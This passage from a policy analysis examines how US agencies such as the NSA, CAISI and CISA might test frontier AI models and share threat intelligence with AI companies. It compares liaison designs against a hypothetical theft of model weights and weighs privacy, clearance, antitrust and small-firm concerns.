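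Companies have some reason to worry, because the NSA secretly tapped Google's data links a few years after Google reportedly asked it for help. The June order calls for confidentiality and limits on use when a company submits a model for testing. NSPM-11 does not set similar limits for the security partnerships, and a nondisclosure agreement that keeps a company's secrets from outsiders might still let NSA staff share them within the agency.

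The best counterevidence is that Anthropic told the government about weaknesses in encryption despite its dispute with the Pentagon. But those weaknesses were too important to hide, and they did not reflect badly on Anthropic's security. A company may be much less open about a break-in or a suspicious employee. If companies have kept such things from the NSA, the public would probably not know.

Supporters of a large role for the NSA argue that no other agency can do the job. VandeHei writes that the NSA is the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the best models and deal with an unexpected encryption crisis. CISA is short of staff and could not replace it. The Brennan Center describes CISA as "in tatters" and says the administration has forced out nearly all its senior career officials. Rajeev Gupta of the cyber insurer Cowbell told SecureWorld that it was unclear whether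 any agency had enough experts to keep up.

Giving one agency all four roles can also be faster than dividing them among several. During the Salt Typhoon intrusions, telecom companies complained that too many agencies were calling them at once. An NSA analyst who has tested a model knows what a thief would gain from it and could quickly judge the urgency of a tip about a planned theft. If a separate agency did the testing, the analyst would first have to get it to release the results.

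These are good arguments for letting testers and analysts share what they know, but much weaker ones for giving the NSA a say over releases, because the agency can warn a company about a spy without that power.

### The case for a civilian evaluator

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models, so the claim that only the NSA can do so is also too strong. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that month. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed agreements with CAISI's predecessor in August 2024 and later renegotiated them, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*.

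Under these agreements, developers often supply the center with versions of a model that have weaker safeguards or none, so that testers can see what the model could do if someone got around its safeguards. The center can test models in classified settings and bring in experts from other agencies, so its results may depend partly on specialists it does not employ. The number of evaluations does not measure how demanding they were.

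OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on the day Trump signed the order, proposes making CAISI the government's main evaluator. Once the center had enough staff and expertise, the most capable models would have to undergo its tests before public release. The center could recommend changes but not block a model, and the developer would publish the findings and its own response. If the center missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. National security agencies would lend the center people and data.

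The plan is stricter than Trump's order because it would make testing compulsory, but it also suits OpenAI, which already knows the center well and would keep the final decision on its own releases. SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) reports that Chris Lehane, an OpenAI executive, said the company would press Trump to hand evaluations to CAISI, and that he worried about confusion over how closely the NSA would examine its models. Sam Altman nevertheless said the order "gets the balance right".

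*OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, by thezvi, quotes a stronger argument for civilian testing from the policy analyst Dean Ball. Ball thinks a civilian agency should run mostly unclassified tests to keep testing from turning into a licensing system, which he thinks secrecy makes more likely. If VandeHei's account is right, something close to what Ball feared has happened. A company will struggle to challenge a test it considers unfair unless it can see the test.

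CAISI's independence is far from certain, however. In a June 26 letter, Senator Ted Budd raised reports that the center had received orders to stop publishing its findings on frontier models (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). The center still does some public work. In October, the AI company Scale released a chemistry-risk benchmark through a partnership with the center, by then abbreviated CAISSI (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026).

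If the tests moved to Commerce, the NSA would still protect companies whose models it uses for spying. The center would also need to borrow NSA experts for the hardest hacking tests, and a company would want to know what information those experts could take back to the NSA.

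## How could a liaison be placed inside an AI company?

In Section 4(c) of NSPM-11, the White House told the NSA and other agencies to form security partnerships with willing AI companies, but it did not specify who should talk to whom or where those people should work. The memorandum also mentions "deep, proactive partnerships with industry," but that passage is about giving agencies the newest models, not about warning the companies that make them. Since early 2025, AI companies, think tanks and former officials have made more detailed proposals, mostly for better channels to the intelligence agencies. None of the main proposals explicitly includes placing an agency officer inside an AI company.

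### Who should companies talk to?

In March 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI sent the White House their ideas for its upcoming AI Action Plan. Anthropic (2025) asked for "classified and unclassified communication channels" between frontier AI companies and the intelligence community. The channels would carry warnings about hackers and anything either side noticed about foreigners misusing AI models. Anthropic also wanted faster security clearances for people in the industry.

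OpenAI preferred to go through the Commerce Department. Lehane (2025) proposed a single "front door" to the government that would give companies "classified threat intelligence" on dangers such as Chinese economic espionage. A company would have one office to call, but a warning from the NSA would have to pass through Commerce first. OpenAI also wanted participating companies to get liability protections, including exemption from state rules on the security of frontier models. A company might join mainly for the exemption and share very little.

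The AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, called for an AI information sharing and analysis center (AI-ISAC). Homeland Security, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the Office of the National Cyber Director were to set it up, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In February 2026, CISA official Nick Andersen described an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). There appears to be no public sign that the center had opened by early December.

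Companies that joined might also hesitate to speak freely. A council called CIPAC used to give legal protection to meetings between officials and industry. Homeland Security's replacement for it omits the old liability protections, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. The AI center might have to rely mainly on the 2015 information-sharing act, which Congress keeps renewing for only a few months at a time.

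The 2026 proposals differ on which agency should lead. *After Mythos*, a memo by Rosen and Covino for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends that the NSA's AI Security Center "extend its existing industry partnership model" to AI developers and the data centers that hold model weights. It also recommends that the DNI's office combine classified intelligence with what companies report to CAISI.

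Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit, instead proposes making AI a critical infrastructure sector and putting CISA in charge of its cybersecurity. Johnson (2026) writes in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* that the change would give AI companies access to free federal services, including tailored threat intelligence. Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official, predicted that agencies would fight over who would lead. CISA's staff cuts would weaken its position in that fight.

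*Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) proposes an AI Threat Fusion Center where officials and companies would exchange classified information. Hersman, who once ran the Pentagon agency that counters weapons of mass destruction, wants the center to start with biological threats. She cites the events of June 2026, when the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models for 18 days. She writes that the two sides had no shared facts or standard procedures and made up the rules as they went along. A center might have helped them agree on the facts, but it would not have settled who had the final say.

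A new institution may not be necessary. *Beyond Corporate Promises*, a paper from CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, points out that agencies can already share threat intelligence with AI companies, although sharing some of it would expose sources or methods. CNAS (2025), another think tank, is less optimistic about voluntary arrangements and expects companies to share less as the disadvantages of openness grow.

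### Four designs

An agency could give a company a named contact, open a permanent chat channel between analysts, send an officer to work at the company, or host one of the company's employees on secondment. Only the last two are embedded liaison. The proposals omit many details, so the table supplies them from existing US models and the rules on classified information.

| Design | Closest US model | Who employs and supervises the person? | What may the person see? | What may the person pass on? |
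|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named contact at each agency | FBI field-office coordinators; the contacts that DSAC members have | Each side employs and supervises its own | The officer sees classified reports; the company's contact sees released versions | Only what the originating agency has released |
| Chat channel between analysts | The NSA's channels with cloud and security companies | Each side employs and supervises its own | Released intelligence and the company's technical findings | Whatever the nondisclosure agreement allows |
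| Agency officer at the company | No permanent one; the 2016 directive allows temporary placements during major incidents | The agency | Agency reports, plus any systems the company chooses to open | To the company, released intelligence; to the agency, what the company approves |
| Company employee at the agency | None open to AI companies | The company pays; the agency directs the daily work | Agency material that the job requires, after vetting | Nothing to the employer until the agency releases it |

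### A hypothetical theft

Suppose NSA analysts read messages between foreign hackers who have stolen the login of a contractor who maintains servers for a frontier AI company. The hackers are using the login to look for the company's model weights, and their activity looks like the contractor's normal work to the company's security software.

Attacks on model weights are a realistic threat. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues studied how to protect weights in a 2024 report for RAND, a research organization. They identified 38 distinct ways to attack the weights, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by a co-author's company. Hogan Lovells' *Picking AI's Brain* lists the misuse of existing logins among the RAND report's nine categories of attack.

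The company needs to know which account the hackers are using, when they logged in and from which internet addresses. It can then disable the account, search its logs and check whether anyone has begun to copy the weights.

**With a named contact**, the warning would probably take one to seven days. The FBI would need a tear line from the NSA before calling the company, and the NSA's deadline for providing one depends on whether the request is urgent. The theft of a frontier model should count as an urgent threat to the country, but the NSA might disagree. The FBI would have a stronger case for urgency if AI were a critical infrastructure sector.

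The call should take minutes because the company would recognize the caller, whereas the utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, took up to a week to verify the FBI's agents. Seven days may still be optimistic, because the intelligence the FBI gave the Democratic National Committee was often about a month old when it arrived.

A named contact could also correct a company's mistaken assumptions between incidents. Gladstone AI, a firm that advises federal agencies, told The Washington Times (2024) that a security official at an AI company was not worried about Chinese theft because no model like the company's had appeared in China. An FBI counterintelligence agent could have explained that a government that steals a model has little reason to publish it.

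With a chat channel, the warning could arrive the same day. The NSA would release its own report directly to the company, a process that Morgan Adamski, the former head of the agency's collaboration center, said now takes hours. Military transport companies that the agency alerted through an existing program also responded within hours. If two contractors at the AI company had similar usernames, the company's analyst could ask in the chat which one the hackers were using.

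However, the company's analyst might not have the authority to lock out a contractor, and a message sent at 2 a.m. on a Sunday might go unread. The channel would also need an emergency telephone number. Anthropic's proposed classified channel could carry more detail, but the company's engineers could do less with the information.

### An officer at the company

If an FBI officer worked at the company, the warning would still take anywhere from hours to a week, because the officer could not pass on the intelligence until the NSA had released it. Even telling an engineer to "check the contractors" might reveal what the agency had intercepted. The officer would probably also have to read the report at an FBI office, since few companies have a room approved for classified documents.

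After the release, the officer would probably save a few hours by going straight to the engineer who could disable the login. In-person help seems to have made a difference at the Littleton utility, but a frontier AI company has far more security staff and would gain less from an officer in the building.

A full-time officer might have little to do between incidents, and the agency could be tempted to fill the time with other work, such as vetting employees or learning about unreleased models. The company and the agency would therefore need to agree in writing on what the officer may not do. Assigning one officer to several companies and arranging visits in advance would probably be cheaper, but the officer would then be closer to a named contact than to an embedded liaison.

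### A company employee at the agency

Britain places company employees inside the government through a scheme called Industry 100. The National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, launched it in 2017 to bring in about 100 people from industry. They usually work there part-time after security vetting, and their employers keep paying them. The centre gets specialists it could not easily hire, and the companies get staff who understand how the government handles threats.

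In the hypothetical theft, an employee on secondment to the NSA might recognize the username as one that the AI company gives to contractors. That could save analysts days if the hackers had not named the company. The employee could also make the tear line more useful by telling the NSA which details the company's engineers would need. But the employee could not warn colleagues until the NSA released the intelligence, so the warning would still take between several hours and a week. Someone who worked at the agency only one day a week would also usually be away when intelligence arrived.

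There appears to be no public case of a warning from an Industry 100 secondee stopping an attack. The scheme is therefore better evidence that such secondments are practical than that they prevent thefts.

An American version would face legal obstacles. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets agencies borrow staff from some outside organizations and share the cost, but it excludes for-profit companies, as the legal research institute LawAI explains in *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025). Other ways of hiring outside experts routinely take three to six months. A top secret clearance with access to compartmented intelligence can take six months to more than a year, so the company and the agency would have to start the process long before any theft.

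AI company employees often own shares or stock options that could create a conflict of interest. Few would want to sell them for a short posting, and restrictions on their later work could last long after it ended. LawAI recommends that Congress consider opening the act to private employers of AI security experts, with safeguards against undue influence.

The conflict of interest would be especially serious at the NSA because the agency tests unreleased models. An employee of one AI company might see the results for a competitor's model or influence how officials judged it. Hosting company employees is less risky at Britain's centre because it is not a regulator. The NSA would need to keep company employees away from all model testing.

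Rosen and Covino instead propose bringing in experts through a National AI Reserve Corps of cleared specialists whom the government could call up in a crisis. Reservists could help investigate the theft, but they would not be a standing liaison because they would not be at work when the intercept arrived. Hersman's center would be closer to a standing liaison, since she suggests staffing it partly through temporary assignments and secondments, so people from AI companies could be there every day.

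### Would the liaison spy on staff and users?

People tell chatbots about their health, their politics and their employers' secrets. An officer working inside an AI company might informally get information that the agency would otherwise need a court order to obtain. Employees might also fear that the officer was watching them. The contractor in the example may have done nothing wrong, but the FBI would want to know whether the hackers had stolen the login or bought it.

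Hersman proposes letting companies share suspicious patterns, high-risk prompts and evidence of foreign targeting, but not "identifiable user logs". Firewalls would stop officials from using the information to punish companies or prosecute people, and the center would have no role in collecting foreign intelligence or in domestic law enforcement.

These limits would help, but removing a user's name does not always hide who wrote a prompt. A scientist who describes an unpublished experiment may be easy to identify. The limits would also be hard to apply to an officer from an existing agency, since the NSA collects foreign intelligence and the FBI enforces the law. A simpler safeguard is to give the officer no access to the company's systems. In the example, the officer only needs to deliver the warning, and the company's engineers can search the logs themselves.

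### Foreign employees and customers

Many AI researchers in the United States are not citizens and cannot get the clearances that this work often requires. If the warning were restricted to citizens, the company might have to exclude the engineer who maintains the servers holding the model weights. Hersman thinks it is unrealistic to share sensitive intelligence widely in companies that employ foreigners. She would rely on a small group of cleared experts, occasional briefings for others, and tear lines.

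That is a reasonable answer for the stolen login, because an instruction to disable one account need not be classified. It works less well if the government wants to explain how a foreign state might use a model to make a weapon. Export-control laws restrict who may receive such information. Hersman warns that a company could face penalties for sharing what it has found, so its lawyers may tell it to share nothing.

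Foreign customers may object for a different reason. A European bank could worry that an NSA officer at an American AI company would read its employees' conversations with the model. After the 2013 disclosures about NSA surveillance, the company's promise that this wouldn't happen might not reassure the bank. The company could publish which agency the officer worked for and what access the officer had, without revealing any warnings. A chat channel would be easier to defend because it puts nobody from the agency inside the company.

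### Would large companies benefit most?

The agencies could not put an officer in every AI startup, and a small company could not easily spare an engineer for a secondment. The largest companies would therefore get the best warnings, and perhaps an advantage in selling to customers who care about security. Smaller developers may need more help. Gladstone AI's Edouard Harris told The Washington Times that security was "far lower" at labs smaller than companies like Google and Microsoft.

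Agencies have good reason to start with the companies whose models would be most valuable to a thief, but they should choose companies based on what needs protecting, not on size or government contracts. Extending a named contact or a chat channel to a small company would also cost little. OpenAI's 2025 proposal was open to both large companies and startups.

Requiring companies to meet strict security standards before they receive intelligence would exclude some that need it. RAND warns more generally that overly strict security requirements could create barriers for small firms. An agency could avoid this by sending urgent warnings to any company under attack and reserving regular classified briefings for companies that could keep the information secure.

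### Sharing without the government

AI companies can also warn each other. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported nonprofit, has an agreement under which its members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities of advanced models. The forum's director, Meserole (2026), told a House subcommittee in *The AI Security Landscape* that building on such relationships would be faster than creating new institutions. Meserole has an interest in favoring a channel the forum already runs, but the AI-ISAC's slow progress supports the argument.

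The forum could not have provided the first warning about the stolen login, since its members do not intercept foreign spies' messages, but it could help the next target. If the contractor's employer also worked for other members, the AI company could tell those members to check the firm's accounts. The AI company could share evidence from its own logs without a tear line, as long as its agreement with the NSA allowed this.

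Non-members would miss the warning unless a member or an agency passed it on. They would include smaller developers and xAI, which was not on Meserole's list of members in June 2026, although Chinese companies had also targeted its models for distillation.

Antitrust law may also make competitors cautious about sharing information. The 2015 information-sharing act exempts exchanges about cyber threats, but a report that a model has learned to help with biological weapons may fall outside it. Meserole asked for clear guidance on what companies can share under antitrust and export-control law. Hersman proposes that a central body combine anonymized data so competitors do not have to exchange it directly. She cites a 2014 statement by the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission as a precedent for sharing information without breaking antitrust law.

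Meserole gave Congress no figures on how many warnings the forum's members had exchanged or acted on. He recommended sending fewer, more useful reports, a lesson participants in CISA's automated feed had already learned.
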